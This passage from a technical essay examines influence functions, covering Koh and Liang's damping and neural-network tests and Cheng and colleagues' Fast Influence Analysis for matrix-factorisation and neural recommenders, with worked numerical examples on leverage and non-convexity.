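| 0.125 | 8 | 7.4 |
| 0.0025 | 400 | 80 |
| −0.005 | −200 | 200 |

The middle rows show the common and the rare feature from the logistic regression example. Damping cuts the ratio between their inverses from 50 to about 11. It therefore reduces the estimated influence of examples with rare features more than that of examples with common ones, which can change the ranking.

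In the last row, damping turns a downward curve into a gentle upward one. The calculation works, but its result depends heavily on $\lambda$. Doubling $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 0.02 would reduce the inverse from 200 to 67, while lowering $\lambda$ to 0.006 would raise the inverse to 1,000.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) explain in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that damping has the same effect as adding a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \tilde\theta\|^2$ for moving away from the trained parameters. A damped influence function therefore estimates the effect of removing an example and letting the parameters adjust under this penalty, which ordinary retraining does not have.

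Damping does not deal with the gradient $g$ that the unfinished training left at $\tilde\theta$. Koh and Liang looked at a single Newton step after giving example $z$ extra weight $\varepsilon$. Ignoring small terms, it changes the parameters by

$$-H^{-1}g \;-\; \varepsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z, \tilde\theta)$$

The first part is the same for every example, and the second is $\varepsilon$ times the influence function. Suppose further training alone would lower the loss on a test image by 0.020, while removing image A would raise it by 0.003 and removing image B would lower it by 0.001. With continued training, the loss would then change by −0.017 without A and by −0.021 without B. The formula gives 0.003 and −0.001. Both are wrong as predictions of the total change, but the difference between them, 0.004, is correct.

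### The result for the network

Koh and Liang again chose a misclassified test image, took the 100 training images with the largest predicted influence, and compared the predictions with the actual changes in loss. The correlation was 0.86, which was encouraging for a model that violated the theory's assumptions in two ways. A straight line through the points accounts for about 74% of the variation in the actual changes, compared with 90% for the best SVM result.

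However, the network was very small because Koh and Liang had to retrain it many times. It had 2,616 parameters, and they trained it on 5,500 images, a tenth of MNIST. The test was also easier because the formula had assigned a large influence to all 100 of the training images they chose. The test could therefore reveal false alarms but not influential images that the formula had missed.

Koh and Liang also used a shortened form of leave-one-out retraining. After removing an image, they continued training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps, 6% of the original training. The starting point makes no difference in a strictly convex model, but it can matter a great deal in a neural network. Bae and colleagues point out that an influence function describes the neighbourhood of the trained parameters, so it is closer to continued training than to a fresh start. The 0.86 is therefore weak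 evidence of how well the formula predicts the result of retraining from a new random start.

Brinkman and Larsson Hörkén measured this difference in their master's thesis, *Finding Influential Examples in Deep Learning Models* (2018), using Koh and Liang's code to train the same type of network on 5,500 images. When they removed one image and continued training, the parameters moved a distance of 0.032. When they removed it and retrained from scratch, the new parameters were 4.49 away from the old ones, about 140 times as far. Nearly all of that larger distance must come from restarting, since they removed the same image both times. They concluded that they could not use retraining from scratch as the standard for this network, so they continued from the old parameters, as Koh and Liang had done.

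Brinkman and Larsson Hörkén found somewhat lower correlations than the original study. The correlation was 0.742 for the same test image, a badly written 6 that the network took for a 2, and 0.805 for a 6 that the network recognised correctly. They tested the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence instead of 100, which may explain part of the gap. Even with continued training, the 500 runs took about three days on one graphics processor. Retraining from scratch took two to three hours each time, so 500 such runs would have taken at least six weeks.

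They also trained the network on only 100 images, and the estimates then showed no correlation with the actual changes. Some estimates were on the order of $10^{13}$, while the actual changes were around 0.01. With 2,616 parameters and 100 images, the loss is almost flat in many directions, and a damped curvature that happens to fall very close to zero would produce estimates this large.

### Finding the source of errors

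Koh and Liang also tried the method on practical problems. In two of them they introduced the fault themselves, so they knew the right answer without retraining.

Koh and Liang tested influence functions on a spam filter, a logistic regression trained on 4,147 emails. They flipped the labels of a random 10% and simulated a person checking emails one by one and correcting the wrong labels. They ranked the emails for checking by each email's influence on its own loss, which approximates how badly the model would do on that email if it had not been trained on it. Over 40 repeats with different flipped labels, checking in this order found the errors faster than checking at random or starting with the emails that had the highest training loss.

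The formula explains why training loss is a worse guide. For logistic regression, an email's influence on itself is proportional to

$$\sigma(-y\theta^\top x)^2 \cdot x^\top H^{-1} x$$

The first factor reflects how badly the model fits the recorded label, which the training loss also measures. The second is large for emails with rare words. Suppose the model gives the opposite of the recorded label a probability of 0.6 for email A and 0.3 for email B, and the second factor is 8 for A and 400 for B. Squaring each probability and multiplying by the second factor gives 2.9 for A and 36 for B. Email B has the lower loss but more than 12 times the influence, because its rare words allowed it to pull the model towards its recorded label. Cook's employment data had shown the same pattern.

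The other problem used records of about 20,000 diabetic patients from more than 100 American hospitals. A logistic regression with 127 features predicted whether a patient would be readmitted within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, 3 of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, leaving 3 readmitted children and 1 who was not. The model then misclassified many children in the test set.

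Influence scores revealed the cause. For a randomly chosen child whom the model got wrong, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The three who had been readmitted made the prediction worse, and the fourth made it better. The model's coefficients did not reveal the cause, because 14 features had larger coefficients than the one that marks a patient as a child.

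Only four patients provided information about the "child" feature, so this is another case of a rare direction. Each patient supplied a substantial share of the feature's curvature, so the formula probably underestimated the effect of removing any one of them. This hardly affects the diagnosis, because the gap was 30 to 40 times. Koh and Liang left open how to estimate the effect of removing a whole group, such as all the patients from one hospital, since the formula relies on the model changing only a little.

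### Two image classifiers that agree for different reasons

For the last application, Koh and Liang compared two models that distinguish photographs of dogs from photographs of fish, each trained on 900 photographs of each animal. One was an SVM with a radial basis function kernel, which measures how similar two images are by the distance between their pixels. The other was Inception v3, a large neural network. They chose a photograph of a fish that both models classified correctly and examined which training images had helped each model classify it.

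In the SVM, a training image's influence fell with its pixel distance from the test image. Nearby fish mostly helped and nearby dogs mostly harmed, much as in a nearest-neighbour method. Influence in Inception depended much less on pixel distance. The two images that helped Inception most had the same distinctive clownfish markings as the test image, while the two that helped the SVM most were only superficially similar to it. Some dog images were also among those that most helped Inception recognise the fish. The two models made the same prediction, but the training images that most influenced it differed. Comparing their outputs on this photograph could not have revealed this difference.

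Using Inception again, Koh and Liang found that an imperceptible change to a single training image could flip the prediction for 335 of the 591 test images that the network had classified correctly.

In both Inception experiments, Koh and Liang trained only the top layer and left the other layers as an earlier training run had set them. These fixed layers turn each photograph into a list of features, and training the top layer on those features is logistic regression, a convex problem. The results therefore don't show how well the formula works when a large neural network is trained in full. The influence scores also leave out every image used to train the fixed layers. Hu and colleagues' early explanations of television recommendations had a similar gap, because they treated the item embeddings as fixed.

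The spam filter, the hospital model and both SVMs were convex too, so Koh and Liang's 2017 evidence for networks in which training changes every layer came from one model with 2,616 parameters. They wrote in their abstract that influence estimates "can still provide valuable information" where the theory breaks down. Their result on that network supports this for a small, smooth model with damping, but it could not show how far the result would extend. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) later found weaker agreement in deeper networks, in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. A matrix factorisation of the Netflix ratings with 50 numbers per embedding has almost 10,000 times as many parameters as Koh and Liang's network.

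## Carrying the method to recommendation in 2018 and 2019

Koh and Liang tested their method on images, emails and hospital records, but not on ratings. In *Explaining Latent Factor Models for Recommendation with Influence Functions* (2018), Cheng, Shen and two colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University made what they believed was the first attempt to use influence functions in a recommender. They called their method Fast Influence Analysis (FIA) and published a revised version at the KDD data-mining conference in August 2019. A position paper from Boston University had already traced matrix factorisation (MF) predictions to past ratings in August 2017, using a simpler calculation. For MF, the two methods share most of their arithmetic.

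### One user's ratings as a linear regression

In a workshop paper, *Exploring explanations for matrix factorization recommender systems (Position Paper)*, Rastegarpanah, Crovella and Gummadi (2017) presented two measures. One is how much each of a user's past ratings contributes to a recommendation, and the other is how much the outcome would change if the user changed one of those ratings. Both assume that the system has many more users than items. Each item's embedding then depends on so many users that one user can hardly change it, so it is reasonable to hold all the item embeddings fixed, as their code, *MF_explan.py*, does. The Netflix data fit this assumption well, with nearly 30 users for every film.

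Once the item embeddings are fixed, finding a user's embedding is an ordinary linear regression. The embeddings of the items the user has rated are the explanatory variables, and the ratings are the outcomes. As in the early explanations of television recommendations, the predicted rating of a new item $i$ is then a sum with one term for each past rating:

$$\hat r_{ui} = \sum_j J_{ij}\, r_{uj}, \qquad J_{ij} = q_i^\top \Big(\sum_k q_k q_k^\top\Big)^{-1} q_j$$

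Both sums run over the items the user has rated. The weight $J_{ij}$ is the derivative of the prediction with respect to an old rating, so if it is 0.3, raising the old rating by one star raises the prediction by 0.3 stars. The code labels this number "influence", but "sensitivity" is clearer because the number measures the effect of changing a rating's value, not removing the rating. Multiplying the sensitivity by the rating gives what the code labels "impact", and the impacts add up to the predicted rating.

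Suppose each embedding is a single number, and a user gave 3 stars to film F, whose embedding is 1, and 4 stars to film G, whose embedding is 2. The best-fitting user embedding is $(1 \times 3 + 2 \times 4)/(1^2 + 2^2) = 2.2$. For a new film T with an embedding of 1.5, the predicted rating is 3.3. F has a sensitivity of 0.3 and an impact of 0.9, while G has a sensitivity of 0.6 and an impact of 2.4. G seems to account for nearly three quarters of the predicted rating.

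Without the rating of film G, however, the user's embedding would be 3 and the prediction for T would be 4.5, so that rating lowers the prediction by 1.2 stars. The model's fitted value for film G is 4.4, above the 4 stars the user gave, so the rating lowers the user's embedding.

### From a test loss to a predicted rating

Cheng and colleagues asked directly how removing a training rating would change a prediction. FIA replaces Koh and Liang's test loss with the predicted rating, because a recommended film normally has no true rating to compare the prediction with. The result is also easier to read, since it is in stars. For MF, the gradient of the predicted rating with respect to the user's embedding is the item's embedding $q_i$, and with respect to the item's embedding it is the user's embedding $p_u$.

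The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Train the recommender as usual.
2. Predict the missing ratings and recommend the $N$ items with the highest predictions to each user.
3. For each recommendation, estimate the influence of every rating by the same user and every rating of the same item.
4. Sort these ratings by influence and show the top $k$.

The 2018 version sorts ratings by the absolute size of their influence, so the list mixes ratings that raised the prediction with ratings that lowered it. In the 2019 version, Cheng and colleagues keep this order for engineers who want to improve the model, but suggest showing customers only the ratings with positive influence.

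One of FIA's selling points was that it needs no change to the recommender. Explainable Matrix Factorization, a 2016 model by Behnoush Abdollahi and Olfa Nasraoui, adds a term to the training loss that favours items popular among a user's neighbours. Cheng and colleagues point out that such constraints can reduce accuracy. In 2018, Georgina Peake and Jun Wang left the trained model unchanged and searched for association rules linking its recommendations to past ratings. But these rules describe which items tend to go together, not how the model reached its prediction, and some recommendations match no rule.

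### Two embeddings and a few hundred ratings

Applying the influence formula directly requires solving a linear system that involves every embedding in the model. Cheng and colleagues noticed that a single MF prediction uses only two of them, the target user's and the target item's, which together contain $2K$ numbers. Only ratings by that user or of that item have a nonzero gradient with respect to those numbers.

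Both observations are exact. FIA then treats the two embeddings, $\theta_t$, and the $n'$ ratings that touch them as a small training problem of their own, with its own Hessian $H_t$, averaged over those $n'$ ratings:

$$\text{influence of } z \approx -\frac{1}{n'}\,\nabla_{\theta_t} \hat r_{ui}^\top\, H_t^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta_t} L(z, \hat\theta)$$

This step is an approximation because it holds all other embeddings fixed, whereas retraining would change them too. It also gives zero influence to any rating that involves neither the target user nor the target item.

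The small problem splits further if the user has not rated the item. No training rating then involves both embeddings, so the user's own ratings act only through $p_u$ and other people's ratings of the item act only through $q_i$. Each half is a linear regression, and the user's half is the one in the Boston University paper. If one leaves out the penalty and the damping, the formula for the influence of the user's rating of item $j$ reduces to

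$$J_{ij}\,(r_{uj} - \hat r_{uj})$$

FIA uses the same sensitivity as before but multiplies it by the error on the old rating, whereas the earlier code multiplied it by the rating itself. A rating that the model fits perfectly therefore has no influence in FIA, however similar the two films are.

For the two-film example, the measures compare as follows:

| | Film F | Film G |
|---|---|---|
| User's rating | 3 | 4 |
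| Model's fitted value | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Sensitivity | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Impact | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| FIA's estimate of influence | +0.24 | −0.24 |
| Actual influence, with film embeddings fixed | +0.30 | −1.20 |

FIA gets both signs right, but it estimates effects of equal size for the two ratings when film G's rating has four times the effect of film F's. The error comes from leverage, which is each rating's share of the curvature for this user, 80% for film G and 20% for film F. Dividing each estimate by one minus the leverage gives the exact influence.

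Two ratings are an extreme case, but leverage also matters for real users. In a linear regression without a penalty, the leverages of the data points add up to the number of parameters. The average user in one of the two data sets Cheng and colleagues used had 28 ratings, so with eight numbers per embedding the average leverage would be about 0.28. The formula's estimate would then be a little under three quarters of a typical effect. Longer embeddings increase this underestimate, and the penalty on large embeddings reduces it.

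### What the restriction saves

Cheng and colleagues compare FIA with what they call basic influence analysis, which applies conjugate gradients to the whole model. They estimate that the basic method takes $O(np)$ time for $n$ ratings and $p$ parameters, because conjugate gradients usually takes only a few steps. FIA runs the same solver on $n'$ ratings and $2K$ parameters, then computes the gradients of the $n'$ ratings and takes the inner products. Each of these two stages takes $O(n'K)$ time, so the total is also $O(n'K)$.

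The average time to explain one MF prediction fell from minutes to about a second:

| Numbers per embedding | Yelp, FIA | Yelp, whole model | MovieLens, FIA | MovieLens, whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.78 s | 460 s | 0.96 s | 291 s |
| 64 | 0.77 s | 927 s | 1.26 s | 371 s |
| 128 | 0.95 s | 1,705 s | 1.24 s | 167 s |
| 256 | 0.93 s | 2,242 s | 1.22 s | 274 s |

The speedup ranges from 135 times on MovieLens with 128 numbers per embedding to 2,411 times on Yelp with 256. Cheng and colleagues write that the basic method can take up to an hour per prediction on MovieLens, although the averages in their table are between three and eight minutes.

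These gains are large, but far smaller than the two complexity formulas suggest. The MovieLens data contain about a million ratings, and with 64 numbers per embedding the model has about 624,000 parameters, so $np$ is roughly 600 billion. An average user and an average film together have about 435 ratings, so $n'K$ is roughly 28,000, or 22 million times smaller. Part of the gap arises because $np$ overstates the work needed for the full model. Each rating involves only two embeddings, so a program that uses this fact can compute a Hessian-vector product in on the order of $nK$ operations, plus one pass over the parameters. The rest of the gap is probably due to fixed overhead, since FIA's time on Yelp barely changed when the embeddings became 32 times longer.

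The difference in speed still determines whether a company with many customers can feasibly explain its recommendations. At the speeds in the table, explaining ten recommendations for each of the 25,815 Yelp users, with 64 numbers per embedding, would take about 55 hours with FIA and seven and a half years with the basic method.

Cheng and colleagues add that $n'$ is usually small and does not depend on the size of the training set. This is doubtful for popular items, which collect more ratings as a service grows. The average Netflix film had nearly 6,000 ratings. The problem is smaller for item-based explanations, because the user's half of the calculation does not need other people's ratings.

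### The shared weights of a neural recommender

Neural collaborative filtering (NCF) breaks the neat restriction to two embeddings. Its prediction also depends on the network's weights, and every rating in the training set helps to fit those. Cheng and colleagues split the parameters into the two embeddings, $\theta_e$, and the shared network weights, $\theta_w$, and add up the influence through each:

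$$-\frac{1}{n'}\,\nabla_{\theta_e} \hat r_{ui}^\top H_e^{-1} \nabla_{\theta_e} L(z, \hat\theta) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_{\theta_w} \hat r_{ui}^\top H_w^{-1} \nabla_{\theta_w} L(z, \hat\theta)$$

$H_e$ is an average over the $n'$ ratings that involve the two embeddings, and $H_w$ is an average over all $n$ ratings. The split leaves out the curvature that links embeddings to weights, so it is already an approximation. The second term also takes a lot of computation, because it needs a pass over the whole training set. Cheng and colleagues drop it, arguing that it is much smaller than the first because $1/n'$ is much larger than $1/n$. On MovieLens, $n'$ is a few hundred and $n$ is a million.

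The argument is incomplete because it holds only if the average curvatures are at least roughly comparable. Each fraction multiplies the inverse of an average curvature, and multiplying that average by the number of ratings gives a total curvature, so the comparison is between two totals. Suppose the removed rating has a slope of 1 for both an embedding entry and a network weight. If the average curvature is also 1 for both, removing the rating moves the embedding entry by 1/435, or 0.0023, and the network weight by 0.000001. But if the average curvature for the network weight is 2,300 times smaller, the two move equally far.

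When a rating gives a ReLU unit a negative input, the loss on that rating has zero slope and curvature with respect to the weights leading into the unit. If only 435 of the million ratings switch a unit on, its incoming weights depend on 435 ratings, just as the embeddings do. Removing one of those ratings could move these weights as far as it moves an embedding, which would change the prediction for any user and item that also switch the unit on.

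There are also many more weights than embedding entries, and small changes in them can add up. We can check this roughly by treating the network as a regression, where leverages sum to the number of parameters. With 16 numbers per embedding, the average leverage through the two embeddings is 32/435, or 0.07. A small network with layers of 16 and 8 units has about 670 weights, so the average leverage through them over a million ratings is 0.0007, a hundred times less. Dropping the second term looks safe in that case. With 256 numbers per embedding and layers of 256 and 128 units, the network has about 164,000 weights, and the average leverage through them is 0.16. Leverage through the embeddings cannot exceed 1, so the second term is no longer negligible. Cheng and colleagues timed FIA on embeddings of up to 256 numbers, but they do not give the size of the models in their accuracy tests.

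Dropping the term brings the computation for NCF back to $O(n'K)$. FIA took less than five seconds per prediction in every NCF test and was roughly 135 to 1,750 times faster than the basic method.

### Checking the estimates by retraining

Cheng and colleagues tested FIA on two public data sets, after removing users and items with fewer than ten ratings. Yelp had 731,671 ratings of 25,677 restaurants, shops and other businesses by 25,815 users. MovieLens 1M had 1,000,209 ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 users. They held back one rating per user and trained on the rest. The solver used damping of $10^{-6}$, a ten-thousandth of the value Koh and Liang had used for their network.

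From the held-back ratings they picked 100 user-item pairs at random. For each pair they estimated the influence of every rating by the user or of the item and selected the single rating with the largest estimate, positive or negative. They then removed that rating, retrained the model several times, and averaged the observed changes. These are the Pearson correlations between the 100 estimates and the 100 averages:

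| Model | Data | 2018 version | 2019 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MF | Yelp | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| MF | MovieLens | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| NCF | Yelp | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| NCF | MovieLens | 0.92 | 0.84 |

The MF results are better than any Koh and Liang had reported for a non-convex model. They are some evidence that holding the other embeddings fixed does little harm, at least for the ratings with the largest estimates. They also suggest that leverage varied little among the ratings in the test, or that the penalty kept it low, since large differences in leverage would have scattered the points.

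The NCF results are harder to interpret. Cheng and colleagues attribute the lower correlations to the missing second term, but they do not report a correlation for the version that includes it. The network's kinks and the randomness of retraining could equally be responsible. The missing-term explanation fits the pattern in the 2019 figures. The number of ratings is about 13,000 times $n'$ on Yelp and only 2,300 times $n'$ on MovieLens, so the missing term should matter more on MovieLens. However, the two data sets hardly differ in the 2018 figures.

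The later version also does not explain why the correlation on MovieLens fell from 0.92 to 0.84, although the data, training settings and timings are identical in both versions. With 100 points, the 95% confidence interval around 0.84 runs from about 0.77 to 0.89, which excludes 0.92, so a different random choice of test pairs is unlikely to explain the fall. A straight line accounts for 85% of the variation in the observed changes at a correlation of 0.92, and for 71% at 0.84.

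Cheng and colleagues had a good reason to check only the largest estimate for each pair. Retraining an MF or NCF model gives slightly different predictions each time, even on the same data, and this noise would hide a small influence. But leaving out the small influences also makes a high correlation easier to get. The remaining influences form a positive group and a negative group with a gap between them, so estimates can correlate well with the true values just by having the right sign. Suppose half of the true influences are positive and half negative, with sizes spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.3 stars. Estimates with the right signs and random sizes from the same range would have a correlation of 0.92 with the true influences. Correct signs alone would not produce a correlation of 0.99 unless the sizes were very similar, so the MF results are more convincing than the NCF ones.

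A neighbour-style explanation also depends on the order of the ratings for a single recommendation, which the test did not measure. Each of the 100 points came from a different user-item pair, so the test cannot show whether the second to fifth entries in a list belong there, or whether FIA gave a low score to a rating that mattered. Cheng and colleagues also ran the basic method on both data sets, but compared only its running time with FIA's. Comparing the influence values would have shown directly how much the restriction reduces accuracy.

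*LoRIF* (2026), a paper on tracing the outputs of language models to their training data, includes a more demanding leave-one-out test, with 50 training examples drawn at random before any scoring. The test used 50 random seeds. For each seed, one model was trained on all the data and 50 more were trained, each without a different one of the 50 examples, for 2,550 runs in total. Runs with the same seed started from the same parameters and processed the data in the same order, which removes much of the noise from the comparison. The correlations were calculated within each of 487 queries and then averaged. A recommender version would calculate the correlation within each recommendation and include ratings with small estimates.

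### The Lion King

To show what an explanation looks like, Cheng and colleagues trained an MF model on MovieLens and picked a random user with 53 ratings. The model predicted that this user would give *The Lion King* 4.04 stars. These were the six most influential of the user's own ratings:

| Film | User's rating | Influence in the 2018 version | Influence in the 2019 version |
|---|---|---|---|
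| *A Close Shave* | 3 | 0.036 | −0.036 |
| *The Best of Aardman Animation* | 3 | 0.034 | −0.034 |
| *The Princess Bride* | 3 | 0.030 | −0.030 |
| *The Last Days of Disco* | 5 | −0.028 | 0.028 |
| *My Fair Lady* | 3 | 0.027 | −0.027 |
| *Dumbo* | 5 | −0.022 | 0.022 |

The signs differ because the definition of influence changed. In 2018, it was the prediction without the rating minus the prediction with it. The 2019 version reversed the subtraction, so a positive number means the rating raised the prediction, but the estimates are otherwise the same.

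Cheng and colleagues find the list intuitive, since most of the films are animations or comedies. The signs make sense too, because the 3-star ratings of similar films lowered the prediction and the 5-star ratings raised it. But the sign in the formula depends on whether a rating is above or below the model's fitted value, so a 3 can raise a prediction if its fitted value was 2.

The sentence they propose showing to the user is less convincing, because it attributes the 4.04 stars "mostly" to these six ratings. Even the largest influence is less than 1% of the predicted score, and the six add up to −0.077 stars. Four of the six lowered the prediction, so they are reasons against recommending the film. The 2019 rule for customers would keep only *The Last Days of Disco* and *Dumbo* from this list, leaving room for ratings with smaller positive influence. Small errors in the estimates would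 also change the order, since neighbouring entries in the table differ by only 0.001 to 0.005 stars.

A user's history can matter even when each rating has only a small effect. *A Close Shave* is an Aardman film, and if one of the user's two Aardman ratings is removed, the model still gets much the same information from the other. Removing both could have a larger effect than one would expect from the two estimates. *Under the Influence* (2026), an evaluation of influence functions, notes that leave-one-out measurements are known to miss such group effects and to be sensitive to randomness in retraining.

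Cheng and colleagues also plotted the influence of every rating that this user gave or this film received. Most were close to zero, and only a small fraction stood out. The researchers saw this as a security risk, because a few abnormal ratings might change a prediction markedly. In this example, though, the ratings that stood out moved the prediction by only a few hundredths of a star.

No users saw these explanations. Cheng and colleagues write that online evaluation was not accessible to researchers. They also decided against the other common measure, the share of recommendations for which a method can produce an explanation. FIA can produce one for every prediction, so they considered its advantage over earlier methods beyond doubt. But a program that listed five of the user's ratings at random would also score 100% on that measure.

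## Whether convexity and smoothness hold in recommendation models

In the 2018 version of their paper, Cheng and colleagues assume that the training loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex, but add that damping can relax this assumption. The MF loss is smooth but not convex, and the NCF loss with ReLU units is neither smooth nor convex. Yet FIA's estimates for MF agreed closely with retraining. The formulas of the two models explain much of this agreement and also show for which users and ratings the estimates should be wrong.

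### A saddle and a valley

The smallest possible MF model has one user, one item and a single number in each embedding. If the rating is 1 and there is no penalty, the loss is $(pq-1)^2$, with gradient and Hessian

$$\nabla = 2(pq-1)\begin{bmatrix} q \\ p \end{bmatrix}, \qquad H = \begin{bmatrix} 2q^2 & 4pq-2 \\ 4pq-2 & 2p^2 \end{bmatrix}$$

At $p = q = 0$ the gradient is zero, but the point is a saddle, which a convex function cannot have. The Hessian there has zeros on the diagonal and −2 off the diagonal. When $p$ and $q$ move by equal amounts in the same direction, the curvature is −2 and the loss falls, and when they move by equal amounts in opposite directions, the curvature is +2 and the loss rises.

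At $p = q = 1$ the model fits the rating perfectly, and all four entries of the Hessian are 2. The curvature is 4 when $p$ and $q$ grow together and 0 when one grows as the other shrinks. It is 0 in that second direction because other pairs with the same product, such as (2, 0.5) and (4, 0.25), fit equally well. The loss is not convex even close to these solutions. At (1.1, 1.1), the curvature in that second direction is −0.42. Li, Lu and colleagues (2016), in *Symmetry, Saddle Points, and Global Optimization Landscape of Nonconvex Matrix Factorization*, make the same point about matrix factorisation in general, where the loss is not jointly convex in the two sets of embeddings, even in a small neighbourhood of the best solution.

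The usual penalty on large embeddings makes the Hessian invertible at the minimum here. Adding $0.1(p^2+q^2)$ moves the minimum to $p = q \approx 0.95$, lowers the prediction to 0.9 and raises the curvature along the valley from 0 to 0.4. The saddle at zero remains, as does a mirror-image minimum at (−0.95, −0.95), but that minimum gives the same prediction.

### Rotations that change no prediction

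With two or more numbers per embedding, the penalty no longer removes every flat direction. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, point out that if one set of embeddings minimises the usual MF loss, rotating all of them together gives another set that also minimises it. The predictions stay the same, and so does the penalty, because a rotation preserves the length of every embedding.

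The Hessian must therefore be singular. The gradient is zero at all of these rotated solutions, so it does not change as the embeddings rotate. The Hessian multiplied by a direction is the rate at which the gradient changes in that direction, so its product with the direction of rotation is zero. With $K = 2$, this direction changes every embedding $(a, b)$ in proportion to $(-b, a)$. *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* (2025) gives the general result that every direction generated by a continuous symmetry of the loss has zero curvature at a stationary point.

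There are $K(K-1)/2$ independent rotations, so if the embeddings use all $K$ dimensions, there is one flat direction for $K = 2$, 2,016 for $K = 64$ and 32,640 for $K = 256$. Because of these flat directions, the $H^{-1}$ in the formula for the whole MF model does not, strictly speaking, exist.

The influence of a rating on a prediction still does. Let $v$ be one of the flat directions. Rotating the embeddings changes no prediction, so the gradient of the predicted score has no component along $v$:

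$$\nabla \hat r_{ui}^\top v = 0$$

The loss on each single rating also stays the same, so $\nabla L(z, \hat\theta)^\top v = 0$. To calculate an influence, one solves $Ht = \nabla \hat r_{ui}$ for $t$ and takes the inner product of $t$ with $\nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$. A solution exists because $\nabla \hat r_{ui}$ has no component in the flat directions. There are many solutions, but they all give the same influence because they differ only by flat directions, which contribute nothing to the inner product.

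The valley of $(pq-1)^2$ shows this with numbers. Suppose the user rated the same item twice, at 0.5 and 1.5, so that the average loss is $(pq-1)^2$ plus a constant. At (1, 1) the gradient of the prediction is (1, 1), and the vectors (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0.25, 0.25) all solve the equation. The gradient of the loss on the rating of 1.5 is (−1, −1). Its inner product with each solution is −0.5, so the estimated influence is 0.25 in every case. (The true influence is 0.5, because each of the two ratings has a leverage of one half.)

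The pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that ignores flat directions, selects (0.25, 0.25). *TLXML* (2025), which traces the behaviour of meta-learning systems to their training tasks, uses the pseudoinverse to define influence and recommends doing the same for ordinary supervised learning. In *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry*, Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026) show that near a local minimum with an invertible Hessian, the same kind of formula gives the exact derivative of a prediction with respect to a training label. Their result does not require global convexity, and they extend it to flat symmetry directions.

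Damping of $10^{-6}$ gives nearly the same answer as the pseudoinverse. In a direction with zero curvature, damping raises the curvature to $10^{-6}$ and makes its inverse a million, but the gradients have no component in that direction, so the large inverse has no effect. This argument is exact only at a minimum. If training stops early, the remaining gradient gives the rotation directions a slight curvature, which may be negative.

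Similarity between embeddings is less robust than influence. Steck and colleagues studied a variant of matrix factorization that penalizes the product of the two embedding matrices instead of each matrix separately. Stretching any dimension of the user embeddings and shrinking the same dimension of the item embeddings by the same factor then changes neither the predictions nor the loss. In a model with as many dimensions as items, one such rescaling makes the cosine similarity between any two different items zero. An explanation that lists the items with the most similar embeddings could therefore be arbitrary. With the usual separate penalties, cosine similarities are unique.

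Rotations also make the distance between parameters a poor test of retraining, since a retrained model can end up far from the original and still predict exactly the same ratings. Rotations cannot explain why Cheng and colleagues got slightly different predictions each time they retrained on the same data. Those differences require either unfinished training or minima that predict different ratings. Li and colleagues found no local minima worse than the global minimum when factorising a symmetric matrix whose entries are all known, but a table of ratings that is 99% empty is a harder case.

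### Two ridge regressions

FIA avoids most of these difficulties by holding all embeddings fixed except those of the target user $u$ and the target item $i$. If the user has not rated the item, the part of the loss that depends on these two embeddings is

$$\underbrace{\sum_{j} (r_{uj} - p_u^\top q_j)^2 + \lambda\|p_u\|^2}_{\text{the user's ratings}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{v} (r_{vi} - p_v^\top q_i)^2 + \lambda\|q_i\|^2}_{\text{the item's ratings}}$$

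These are the two linear regressions from before, with a penalty on large coefficients that makes them ridge regressions. The Hessian of the user's half is

$$2\Big(\sum_j q_j q_j^\top + \lambda I\Big)$$

so its curvature is at least $2\lambda$ in every direction. Both halves are strictly convex and have a single minimum each. The rotations no longer matter, because rotating one user's embedding while the item embeddings stay put changes the predictions.

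For MF, FIA applies the influence formula to a convex problem that replaces the original non-convex one. The approximation comes from this replacement. The chain rule adds no error, because the predicted rating is linear in $p_u$ when $q_i$ is fixed. If the user had already rated the item, a term $(r_{ui} - p_u^\top q_i)^2$ would couple $p_u$ and $q_i$ and could make the problem non-convex again. This seldom matters, since recommenders mostly suggest unrated items, and Cheng and colleagues tested FIA on ratings they had held back from training.

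Fixing the other embeddings ignores the fact that when a user's embedding moves, retraining also adjusts the embeddings of the other films that user has rated. The adjustment is tiny for a film with 6,000 ratings but can be large for one with few. If nobody else has rated a film, and we ignore the penalty, joint training can fit the film's embedding to that one rating whatever the user's embedding is, so the rating provides no information about the user's taste. FIA holds the film's embedding fixed, so the same rating counts as firm evidence about the user. Cheng and colleagues excluded this extreme case by dropping items with fewer than ten ratings, but a milder version should remain for items just above the limit.

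### Leverage and short histories

Even if the other embeddings did stay fixed, leverage would make FIA's estimates too small in magnitude. In the earlier example with two films, one minus leverage is 0.8 for film F and 0.2 for film G. Dividing FIA's estimates of +0.24 and −0.24 by these numbers gives the true values, +0.30 and −1.20.

The same repair works with a penalty. If the penalty on the user's embedding stays the same when a rating disappears, the algebra of ridge regression gives the exact influence of the user's rating of item $j$:

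$$\frac{J_{ij}\,(r_{uj} - \hat r_{uj})}{1 - h_j}, \qquad h_j = q_j^\top\Big(\sum_k q_k q_k^\top + \lambda I\Big)^{-1} q_j$$

Here $J_{ij}$ is again the sensitivity of the prediction to the old rating, now with $\lambda I$ added inside its matrix inverse. With $\lambda = 1$, the user's embedding in the two-film example shrinks from 2.2 to 1.83, the prediction for film T falls from 3.3 to 2.75, and the figures become:

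| | Film F | Film G |
|---|---|---|
| User's rating | 3 | 4 |
| Model's fitted value | 1.83 | 3.67 |
| Sensitivity | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Leverage | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| FIA's estimate of influence | +0.29 | +0.17 |
| Estimate divided by one minus leverage | +0.35 | +0.50 |

Refitting the user's embedding confirms the last row, since the prediction falls to 2.40 without film F and to 2.25 without film G. FIA now ranks the two films in the wrong order, so an explanation limited to one film would name F, although G raised the prediction more.

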